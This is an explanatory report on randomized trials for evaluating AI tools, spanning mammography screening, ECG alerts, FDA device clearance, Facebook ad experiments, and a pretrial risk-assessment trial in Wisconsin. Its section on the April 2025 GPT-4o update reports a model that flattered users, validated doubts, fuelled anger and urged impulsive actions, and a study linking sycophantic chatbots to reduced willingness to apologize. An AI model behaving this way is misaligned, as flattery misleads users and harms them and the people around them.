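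According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI reduced the work of reading scans by 44%, and screening found 29% more cancers. Detecting the extra cancers is not clearly a benefit, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. A woman whose scan reveals one may have surgery she didn't need, yet her case counts as a success if the measure is the number of cancers detected.

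Interval cancers are more informative. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Some were visible on the scan but radiologists missed them, while others grew quickly afterwards. Women often discover them by noticing a lump, so counting them doesn't depend on the software's output. If AI helps radiologists catch dangerous cancers early, fewer interval cancers should follow.

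Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a chosen margin, here 20%. It succeeded, because the upper limit of the confidence interval was an 18% increase.

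The MASAI trial of mammography screening did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presented the trial's 12% difference as an established reduction, but the rates imply about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Chance could easily produce a gap of 11. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to reliably detect a true difference of this size.

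The result for sensitivity looks firmer. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, a difference that chance would seldom produce (p = 0.031). But sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if they are harmless. Radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, calculated from the published figures. If interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

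Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, and about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have appeared later, and finding those early may help, but some might never have appeared. Later screening rounds could help separate the two, because cancers that AI found early should be missing from the later counts.

The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), which is encouraging, though Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively. For now, the best argument for the software is that radiologists using it did the job about as well with far less reading. That would hold even if the 12% reduction in interval cancers weren't real, and it matters where radiologists are scarce.

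### An alert followed by fewer deaths

A trial in Taiwan measured deaths directly. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested a model that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying. The trial included 15,965 patients under 39 physicians and randomized, for each patient, whether the physician would receive the AI's report. The report included a warning if the patient's score was above the 95th percentile of a reference population, as it was for about one hospital patient in ten.

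Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a review of the field, found no other randomized trial that reported a mortality benefit as its main outcome.

If the groups were equal in size, the alert group had roughly 56 fewer deaths. The reduction makes sense because the benefit was concentrated among patients with high-risk ECGs, who also received more intensive care when their physicians saw the alert.

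The size of the benefit is doubtful, though. The confidence interval barely excludes no effect, and even if the alerts reduced deaths from 4.3% to 3.6%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 60% chance of reaching statistical significance. Trials that reach significance despite such a limited chance tend to overestimate the effect, because a lucky sample probably helped them. Many of the researchers may also profit from use of the algorithm outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

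It is also unclear how the alerts saved lives. Among high-risk patients, cardiac deaths fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, but with about 800 such patients in each group, that is a drop from about 19 deaths to 2. Most of the 56 lives saved must have been among other patients or involved other causes of death. The score also predicted deaths from sepsis and cancer, so it may have worked as a general sign of serious illness that prompted physicians to look again.

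In a different Taiwanese trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, alerts about weak pumping of the heart made no detectable difference to deaths within 30 days (4.3% with alerts, 4.5% without). This is weak evidence against the first result, because the model was designed to detect one heart condition rather than overall risk of death. Repeating the first trial at other hospitals would be much more informative.

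Whatever the true effect, the design is suited to testing advice that experts cannot check, because it compares deaths between the trial groups and does not require physicians to agree with the model.

### How many patients a trial needs

Trials that count deaths are rare partly because they have to be large. Let p₁ be the share of patients who have the bad outcome without the tool and p₂ the share who have it with the tool. For the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately

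n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the sum in square brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0148, or about 0.0344. Multiplying by 7.84 and dividing by 0.005² gives about 10,800 patients in each group. Cluster randomization raises this to about 16,200, using the design effect of 1.5 that the Kenyan trial's planners assumed.

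| Fall in the outcome | Patients per group | With a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| 2.0% to 1.75% | 46,200 | 69,300 |

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the benefit roughly quadruples the trial.

The median trial in Han and colleagues' review had 359 patients, or about 180 per group. That is enough to detect a rise in polyp detection from 30% to 44%. But if 2% of patients would normally die, a trial of that size would probably miss the effect of a tool that prevented every death.

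*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between outcomes that researchers can clearly attribute to the model and those that matter more to patients, such as death. Even in a randomized trial, deaths from causes the model doesn't affect dilute its measured effect. If 4% of patients on a ward die, a quarter of those deaths are from sepsis, and a tool prevents one sepsis death in five, total deaths fall only from 4.0% to 3.8%. A trial would need about 147,000 patients per group to detect that difference. Counting only sepsis deaths would reduce that to about 35,000, but somebody would have to decide which deaths were due to sepsis, and the count would miss any deaths the tool caused in other ways.

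Even a very large trial will find little benefit from a tool that changes little in practice. The largest trial in the cardiology review covered 1.55 million patients in the United Kingdom and tested training and support for using AI stethoscopes in routine care. New diagnoses of heart failure did not rise (rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

### Selling a device without an outcome trial

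A company that wants to sell a medical device in the United States rarely has to run a randomized trial. By September 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed 1,614 AI-enabled devices, according to Bertalan Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Of these, 1,553 (96%) came through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older one. Only 21 went through premarket approval, which is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. None of the listed devices used a large language model.

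Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every device on the list in December 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. For three of the 34, the main outcome was one patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Only 12 of the 34 had posted results.

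Three is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links in the FDA's public summaries, so they would tend to miss trials that began after clearance, and they could not open some of the links. They acknowledge this, and that they did not compare these devices with ones that don't use AI, many of which reach the market by the same route. Even if the true number were ten times higher, the trials would cover only about 2% of devices.

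Under these rules, companies have little financial reason to run randomized trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors reward clearance more than evidence of benefit, and that insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that patients do better. To run a trial across several hospitals, a company has to pay for training staff and connecting the software to different record systems, and the trial may show that the product doesn't work.

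Good trial results don't guarantee adoption. In *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, Topol points out that although 44 randomized trials support AI assistance in colonoscopy, it has not become standard practice, while language models have spread through medicine with far less evidence.

### Software that changes before the results arrive

A trial can also outlast the software it tests, especially with language models, which change faster than mammography software. MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). The first woman joined in April 2021, and the final results appeared in January 2026. Much of the delay was unavoidable, because an interval cancer can take two years to appear.

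A trial result for an older version of an AI system is still useful if the new version does the same job in much the same way. If an update makes breast-screening software slightly better at ranking scans by risk, screening is unlikely to get worse. But an update can also change how many alerts doctors receive, and doctors may start to ignore a system that interrupts them twice as often. Many trial reports omit the algorithm's version, so readers can't compare it with the new one. Ong and colleagues list this among the most common omissions.

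Hospitals can narrow the uncertainty by running both versions on the same past cases. If the advice differs for only 2% of patients, and doctors respond to identical advice as before, the update can change outcomes only among that 2%. This is reassuring for common outcomes. But if a bad outcome affects only 2% of patients, an update that changes the advice for another 2% could in theory double the number of bad outcomes, so somebody has to look at the cases in which the versions disagree.

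### Should regulators require trials?

Abulibdeh and colleagues want regulators to require trials in stages, as they do for drugs. Companies would first test a device on varied past data, then on at least 500 patients in ordinary care. After clearance, they would test it on at least 2,000 patients at several sites and measure outcomes that matter to patients.

The argument for randomized trials is that models that perform well in development often perform worse in hospitals. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a sepsis model used at more than half of US hospitals. An independent study found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Even an accurate model may not help if doctors already know what it predicts, or if they can't do anything useful in response to an alert. Regulators don't accept a new drug just because it resembles an older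 one, and software that influences treatment can do as much harm as a drug.

The proposed trials are too small for many of the outcomes they are meant to measure. With 1,000 patients in each group, a trial can reliably detect a fall in an outcome's rate from 2.0% to about 0.6%, which few tools will achieve. Making every trial large enough is unrealistic. The FDA list includes 335 devices authorized in 2025. If each needed 21,600 patients to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, their trials would require more than seven million patients.

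Most of those devices don't need such a trial. About three-quarters of the devices on the list are for radiology, and for software that reads images, Han and colleagues suggest a paired design in which the AI and the radiologist read the same scans. Each patient serves as their own comparison, so the design removes confounding and needs far fewer patients. It works when a biopsy or later scan can show which reading was right. Polyp detection can't be tested this way because doctors usually remove the polyps they find, so a second reader can't look for them again.

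Requiring outcome trials makes most sense for AI tools that advise on treatment, because a patient cannot receive two treatments to show which was better, and for alerts meant to change treatment. A Taiwanese trial with 39 physicians shows that such trials are feasible, although it probably needed more patients. Regulators could clear a tool on condition that the company completes a trial by a fixed date and publishes the result whatever it is, which would also reduce publication bias.

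Updates remain the hardest part of such a rule. When a new version of an ordinary tool disagrees with the old one, specialists can review the cases and say which version was right, so the company may not need another trial. If a tool's advice is better than specialists can judge, their review cannot show which version was right, and the company would have to randomize patients again.

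## A/B tests at technology companies

An A/B test is a randomized trial run on the users of a digital product. Software assigns each user at random to the current version (A) or a changed one (B), records what people in each group do, and compares the averages. The company doesn't have to recruit participants or phone them afterwards, because they already use the product, which logs their clicks and purchases anyway. Large platforms hardly face the shortage of participants that limits medical trials, since even tens of thousands of people per group are a small fraction of their users.

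Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run 10,000 to 100,000 or more A/B tests a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports what 26 experts from online platforms and universities agreed on at a workshop. Most tests last two weeks or less.

A company that doesn't randomize can be very wrong about what its decisions caused, as advertising on Facebook shows. A company can also randomize and still make the wrong decision, as OpenAI did with an update to ChatGPT in April 2025.

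### How Facebook tests an advertisement

To measure how many purchases an advertiser's ads caused, Facebook randomly divides the people the advertiser wants to reach into a test group and a control group. Each time one of them opens a page, an automatic auction chooses the ad based on the advertisers' bids, the predicted chance that this person will respond, and the quality of the ad. The auction works the same way for both groups, but if the tested ad wins for someone in the control group, Facebook shows the runner-up instead. The control group therefore sees what it would have seen if the campaign had never run.

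Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, analysed 15 of these experiments. One covered a retailer's two-week campaign aimed at 25.5 million people. In the test group 0.045% bought something online, compared with 0.033% in the control group. (The researchers scaled the purchase rates by a secret constant to protect the advertisers, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

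Only 37% of the test group saw the ad. Some of the others never visited Facebook during the campaign, and for some the ad lost its auctions. If the ad affected only people who saw it, the whole difference of 0.012 percentage points came from them, and dividing by 0.37 gives an effect of about 0.033 points per viewer. Among viewers, 0.079% bought, so about 0.046% would have bought without the ad. The ad raised their purchases by 73% (95% confidence interval 49 to 103%), an increase that advertisers call the lift.

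Most advertisers run campaigns without a control group. Without one, the retailer could only have compared viewers with people in its target audience who hadn't seen the ad, and who bought at a rate of 0.025%. This comparison gives a lift of 216%, about three times the true figure, because viewers would have bought nearly twice as often as the others even without the ad. (Gordon and colleagues give 316%, but that is the ratio of the two rates, not the increase.)

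Whether a user sees an ad is confounded with how likely they are to buy, and much of this confounding is deliberate. As a campaign goes on, Facebook's software learns what kind of person tends to buy and raises the advertiser's bids for people like that. Rival advertisers outbid the advertiser for some users and not others. People who spend more time on Facebook see more ads, and because they are also online more in general, they do more of their shopping online.

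### Trying to correct the records

Gordon and colleagues then set aside the control group and tried to estimate the true lift from the test group alone. The crudest of their six methods compared viewers with non-viewers of the same age and gender. The other five could also use Facebook profiles, census data and users' activity records. Some compared viewers with non-viewers who had been about equally likely to see the ad, some used regression to predict what viewers would have bought without seeing it, and some did both.

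For the retailer, the five more elaborate methods gave lifts between 37% and 100% when they used all the data, and one of them was almost exactly right at 74%. The estimates were much less accurate for other campaigns. In one, the experiment found a lift of 2.4%, and the lowest of the other estimates was 1,306%. Only 6.6% of the test group had seen that ad, so the software probably had plenty of room to select the people most likely to buy. In another campaign, the experiment also found a lift of 2.4%, but every method except matching on age and gender gave a negative estimate, so the advertiser would have concluded that its ads were driving customers away.

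In seven of the 14 campaigns that measured purchases, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three. An advertiser with no control group could not have reliably told whether its own estimate was that far off.

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested whether more data and newer methods would do better. They had 663 experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's own prediction of how likely the user was to respond to the ad. They used two methods. Stratified matching sorts users into 100 bands by their estimated chance of seeing the ad, then compares viewers with non-viewers within each band. Double machine learning trains one model to predict who sees the ad and another to predict who buys, then combines them so that errors in either model distort the estimate less.

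| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Median lift by double machine learning | Median lift by stratified matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding a product to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The medians make the methods look better than they were, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. For final steps, the typical gap between double machine learning and the experiment was 57 percentage points, while the typical true lift was 5%. (The version published in 2023 gives a gap of 62 points and a lift of 6%.) Double machine learning beat the plain comparison of viewers with non-viewers in about four cases out of five, but it seldom removed enough of the bias to be useful.

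### Why 5,000 facts about each user were not enough

The analysis without a control group used the same campaigns, users and purchases as the experiments, so the gap between their results didn't come from measuring different things. Some of the gap is due to chance, since the experiments also have errors, but three-quarters of the double machine learning estimates differed from the experimental results by more than chance would readily explain. The main cause was how Facebook had chosen who saw the ads.

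Gordon and colleagues call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Facebook's software chooses again at every auction, using predictions it keeps updating and bids from the rivals competing at that moment. The researchers had the prediction from the first auction in which the ad was considered for a user, but not from later ones. Facebook doesn't store all the inputs to each auction, partly because there are probably billions of auctions a day and doing so would be very expensive.

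In the study of 15 experiments, Gordon and colleagues calculated how informative an unrecorded fact about users would have to be to account for the error. For some campaigns, it would have to explain more than all the recorded facts combined.

The methods did somewhat better for campaigns seeking new customers than for those aimed at people who had probably already dealt with the company. But the average error was high even in the favourable settings.

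The same difficulty can arise when an AI system chooses which patients get a treatment. If the hospital stored everything the system used, and doctors never overrode it, analysts would know much more about why each patient was chosen than they do when a doctor chooses.

### Drug trials reproduced from insurance records

Medicine has a more encouraging record. In the RCT-DUPLICATE project, researchers tried to reproduce the results of 32 randomized drug trials using three US insurance claims databases. They picked trials whose treatments, outcomes and entry requirements they could identify in the claims, then compared patients whose doctors had happened to prescribe one treatment or the other.

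*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between the two sets of results, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Agreement was better when the claims-based study could closely copy the trial's design.

Heyard and colleagues later investigated the disagreements using 29 of the 32 trials, in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials and Their Non-Randomized Emulations*. Three features of the trials accounted for much of the variation. Some treatments began in hospital, where the claims data didn't record them. Some trials made patients stop an existing medicine when they joined, which doctors seldom do in ordinary practice. And some drugs took a long time to work, so the records tended to miss part of their effect.

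In such cases the claims data may differ from the trial because they measure a different effect, rather than because they are wrong. A trial that stops one drug and starts another measures the effect of both changes, while the claims mostly show what happens when patients add the new drug to what they already take.

RCT-DUPLICATE chose its trials partly because they looked feasible to reproduce, so Wang and colleagues also reviewed the wider literature. They found 106 comparisons between a trial and an attempt to reproduce it from other data, nearly all about drugs. The correlation between the trials' results and the reproductions' results was only 0.58 overall, but 0.83 among the 62 attempts that copied the trial's design most closely. In 79% of all the comparisons, the two results were close enough for chance to explain the difference. That figure should have been about 95% if chance were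 the only source of disagreement.

Even these numbers may be too favorable. Only 17 of the 49 studies in the review had publicly registered their plans, and researchers who already know a trial's result can drift towards choices that reproduce it. An older review of drug research, *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, found little difference on average between trials and studies without randomization, but the differences were extreme in 43% of individual comparisons.

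Doctors' choices between drugs probably also cause less bias than Facebook's choices between users. Two doctors may prescribe different drugs to similar patients out of habit, and the patient's main illnesses are in the claims. Facebook's software is designed to find the people most likely to buy, and much of the data it uses is unavailable to the analyst. So records can be a reasonable substitute for a trial when they contain the main reasons for each decision and the analyst can copy the design of a proper trial. But without running the trial, the analyst usually can't confirm that the records contain those reasons.

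### The ChatGPT update that users preferred

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

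Before releasing the new model, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users. It measured how often they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, which answers they preferred when shown two side by side, and how much they used the product. These results looked good, as did the automated evaluations. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. It gave more weight to the users' responses than to the testers' concerns and released the model.

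*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), cites four employees who said that the winning version, known internally as HH, had made users more likely to return each day. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem.

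Nothing suggests that the randomization failed. The test measured whether people would like the new model and use it more over a short period, and apparently they did. It did not measure whether the model's advice was good for them, and a larger test of the same kind would only have measured their approval more precisely.

The test was also a poor check on the training, because OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the signals used to train the model and then used the same sort of clicks to judge it. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both the training and the test.

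Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran a randomized test that measured more than users' approval. They asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, and randomly assigned them to a sycophantic or non-sycophantic version. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

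A company that looked only at the ratings would have released the flattering model. The experiment doesn't prove that the advice was harmful in each case, because the chatbot was given only one side of the argument and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. It also measured what people intended to do rather than what they did. But an earlier experiment in the same paper found larger effects using written disputes in which other people had judged the user to be in the wrong. The version published in *Science* in 2026 reaches the same conclusion from three experiments with 2,405 participants.

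User ratings are weaker evidence than the physicians' ratings in the Kenyan trial. The physicians knew more than the clinicians they were grading, but users usually ask for advice because they don't know the answer, so they are even less able than the physicians to recognize superhuman advice.

### Proxies and short tests

A proxy outcome is something a researcher measures in place of what they care about, because it is quicker or easier to observe. For example, clicks can stand in for satisfaction, or a week's use for a year's. Companies need proxies to make thousands of decisions a year, and the proxies often work well for the companies' own purposes. Netflix looked back at 200 tests and found that the results at two weeks and at two months would have led to the same decision 95% of the time. Researchers at Microsoft found no test in which a statistically significant effect later became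 significant in the opposite direction.

Sigerson and colleagues report that most of the workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare. There is little public evidence, though, because companies run few long tests and choose them selectively. Participants also agreed that reversals are more common when a company changes the quality of what it shows people.

Facebook turned off some of its defences against clickbait and other poor content for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but by three months they were watching more than a comparison group.

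Flattery may be like clickbait in this respect, in which case a longer test of the GPT-4o update would have warned OpenAI. A week is short for such a test. On social media, an effect on the number of daily visitors can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect grows along a smooth curve that levels off, a seven-day test measures about 15% of it, and detecting an effect that small takes roughly 45 times as many users as detecting the full effect.

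But extending the test would not have fixed the choice of outcome. The long-term results in these examples measure whether people keep using the product, and people may go back for years to someone who tells them what they want to hear. In a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to have worse outcomes. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused those outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use it more. Still, a company can't tell from the number of visits whether a rise in use is a good or bad sign.

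A proxy can also stop predicting the long-term outcome once people try to raise it. One workshop participant described finding that use on day 7 predicts use on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise use on day 7 without doing much for use on day 60.

### Users who affect one another

An A/B test compares two groups and assumes that what happens to one doesn't affect the other. Statisticians call such an effect interference. It was probably minor in the Facebook experiments. Someone in the test group might have shown the ad to a friend in the control group, which would have made the ad look slightly less effective than it was.

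Advice can cause more serious interference when people compete. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 flats, and a chatbot helps a random half of them write their applications. Of the 100 with help, 60 get a flat, compared with 40 of the rest. The test shows a gain of 20 percentage points. But if everyone gets the chatbot, there are still only 100 flats, and half the applicants miss out. The test correctly measured the advantage of having help that others lack, which disappears when the company launches the chatbot for everyone. A test of an AI system that recommends investments could have the same problem if users bid for the same shares.

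With sycophancy, interference could even make the worse product look better. If a chatbot persuades someone not to apologize, some of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel. That person may not use the chatbot at all, so the harm doesn't appear in the test results. Or they may be in the comparison group, where their unhappiness lowers that group's average and makes the flattering version look better.

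The usual remedy is cluster randomization, which assigns whole towns or regions to one version so that most people who affect each other get the same one. This loses much of the advantage of having so many users. One study of search advertising randomized 210 media markets, and a chatbot company that did the same would have 210 units to compare instead of hundreds of millions.

Algorithms can carry effects between groups too. If a system keeps learning from everyone's data during a test, what it learns from one group can change what the other group sees. Sigerson and colleagues note that keeping the data separate doesn't fully solve this, because the system may then behave differently in the test than it will after launch.

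### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers and let some users try new models early. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. It said it would still track whether people came back, because it takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

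Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and that the company kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. GPT-5, which replaced it in August 2025, was less validating, and a team that included Stanford psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

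Companies could measure the results of advice more directly by asking a random sample of users in each group, some months later, what had happened to them. Asking about events would be better than asking about satisfaction, because flattered users may be pleased with a bad decision. If 20% of people who ask a chatbot about leaving their job are out of work six months later, and a better model would reduce that to 19%, a test would need answers from about 25,000 people in each group to detect the difference. That is a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. The method would also work for superhuman advice.

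Many people would not reply to such a survey, and some would reasonably object to the questions. The answers would also arrive late. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so the company would probably have replaced the model it was testing by the time a six-month test finished.

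## Randomizing the advice given to judges in Dane County, Wisconsin

No court could decide at random who waits for trial in jail, so in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab instead randomized whether the judge saw a recommendation before deciding. The judge still made every decision. The recommendation changed some decisions, but the researchers could not detect that it improved them.

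### The tool and the hearing

People arrested in Dane County soon appear before a court commissioner, whom the researchers call a judge. The judge chooses between a signature bond, which requires no payment, and cash bail, which requires a deposit before release. This choice doesn't fully determine who is released. Some people pay the bail and go home, and some people with a signature bond stay in jail because, for example, immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

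The recommendation comes from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a simple scoring instrument rather than a modern AI model. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid scientists to develop it. The PSA adds up points for nine facts about a person's age, charges and criminal record, and does not use race or gender. The points determine two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a violent crime. Under the county's rules, the recommendation is cash bail if either score is 5 or 6, if the person is flagged for violence, or if the person faces certain serious charges.

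*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) lists the tool's weights, so anyone can work out a score by hand. For example, a 21-year-old charged with a non-violent offence might have another charge pending and one earlier misdemeanour conviction. The pending charge adds three points for new crime, the conviction adds one and the person's age adds two. Six points convert to a score of 4, so the tool recommends a signature bond. If the person had also missed a court date in the past two years, a seventh point would raise the score to 5, and the tool would recommend cash bail.

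The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In a random half of hearings, the judge and the lawyers on both sides received the PSA. Judges could ignore it, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*. The most detailed analyses use interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases, all heard by one judge, who had the PSA in 948 of them. The researchers recorded whether each person later missed a court date (18% did), faced a new criminal charge or arrest (25%), or faced one for a violent offence (about 6%).

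### Outcomes that the decision hides

Researchers face the selective labels problem because they can find out whether someone a judge releases commits a new offence, but nobody learns what someone kept in jail would have done outside.

A judge can make two kinds of correct decision and two kinds of error, depending on what the person would do if given a signature bond.

| | Judge gives a signature bond | Judge sets cash bail |
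|---|---|---|
| Person would not offend on a signature bond | Correct release (seen) | Unnecessary bail (unseen) |
| Person would offend on a signature bond | Missed risk (seen) | Correct bail (unseen) |

Researchers can count everyone in the right-hand column, but they can't tell how many belong in each cell.

In the trial, 80 of the 1,410 people who got a signature bond (5.7%) went on to commit a new violent offence, as did 29 of the 481 who got cash bail (6.0%). These rates could mean that the judge set bail for more dangerous people and the bail prevented some of their violence. They could also mean that those people were no more dangerous than the rest and the bail did nothing.

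### Comparing the judge with and without the advice

Ben-Michael and colleagues showed how to tell from the trial whether the advice reduced the judge's mistakes, even though nobody can count them all. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases, with these invented results.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new offence | 600 | 630 |
| Signature bond, new offence | 150 | 140 |
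| Cash bail | 250 | 230 |

The second row shows that the advice reduced missed risks by 10. Unnecessary bail is harder to count, because the 250 people given bail in one group and the 230 in the other include some who needed it and some who didn't. But people were assigned to the groups at random, so about the same number in each, N, would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Without advice, the judge released 600 of them, so N − 600 got unnecessary bail. With advice, the judge released 630, so N − 630 did. N is unknown, but whatever it is, the advice spared 30 people unnecessary bail. If N is 700, the number fell from 100 to 70, and if N is 800, it fell from 200 to 170. Counting both kinds of mistake, the judge made 40 fewer with advice.

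Not everyone will think the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore score a decision-maker by

R = (share of missed risks) + ℓ × (share of unnecessary bail)

where ℓ is how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a missed risk, and a lower R is better. In this example the advice reduces both, so it wins for any ℓ. If it had led the judge to release more people of both kinds, the answer would depend on ℓ.

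With this argument, researchers don't need to know why the judge decided as they did, which is a great advantage over the attempts to correct Facebook's advertising records. The comparison still works even if the judge reacted to a defendant's manner or a lawyer's tone.

The analysis assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the bail decision. PBS Wisconsin reported a hearing at which the commissioner announced that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", so some defendants knew about the advice. There is little reason to think that knowing would change whether they committed a crime. A more serious worry is that the tool also recommended a level of supervision, and judges could order monitoring or drug tests. If the advice changed those conditions, a signature bond did not mean quite the same treatment in both groups. Ben-Michael and colleagues leave these conditions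 out of their analysis.

The analysis also assumes that the advice in one case doesn't affect the decision in the next. The same judge heard cases with and without the advice and could have applied what they learned from the tool to the cases without it, which would hide some of the tool's effect, as may have happened in Kenya. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this assumption more credible, and they cite evidence from an earlier analysis that is consistent with it.

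### Why the tool alone can only be bounded

No judge handed decisions over to the tool, so no group in the trial shows what would have happened if the tool had made them. But researchers can calculate what it would have recommended in every case. Where the tool and the judge agree, they make the same mistakes, which cancel out, so only their disagreements affect the comparison. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) uses the same cancellation to compare policies from ordinary records, and proves that it can give a narrower range for the difference between them than assessing each policy separately.

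In the 1,000 invented cases without advice, suppose the tool would have set bail for 200 people whom the judge released, of whom 60 offended and 140 didn't. Letting the tool decide would have avoided 60 missed risks and added 140 cases of unnecessary bail. Suppose the tool would also have released 90 people for whom the judge set bail. Nobody knows how many of those 90 would have offended if released, so the researchers have to consider every possibility.

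| | If none of the 90 would offend | If all of the 90 would offend |
|---|---|---|
| Change in missed risks | 60 fewer | 30 more |
| Change in unnecessary bail | 50 more | 140 more |
| Change in all mistakes | 10 fewer | 170 more |

The tool would certainly have caused more unnecessary bail than the judge did, but it might or might not have made more mistakes overall. Statisticians call this partial identification. The data limit the answer to a range, and collecting more cases of the same kind would not shrink the range to a single number. It can still be enough to settle the question for some values of ℓ. If unnecessary bail is more than 1.2 times as bad as a missed risk, the judge does better than the tool even in the left-hand column. (Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow their ranges a little further by combining both groups, since the judge released somewhat different people in each.)

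### What the trial found

The judge paid some attention to the tool. The judge disagreed with its recommendation in 30% of cases when the recommendation was hidden and 24% when it was shown, a difference of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. The share of people given cash bail stayed at about 25%, so the advice mainly changed who was given cash bail.

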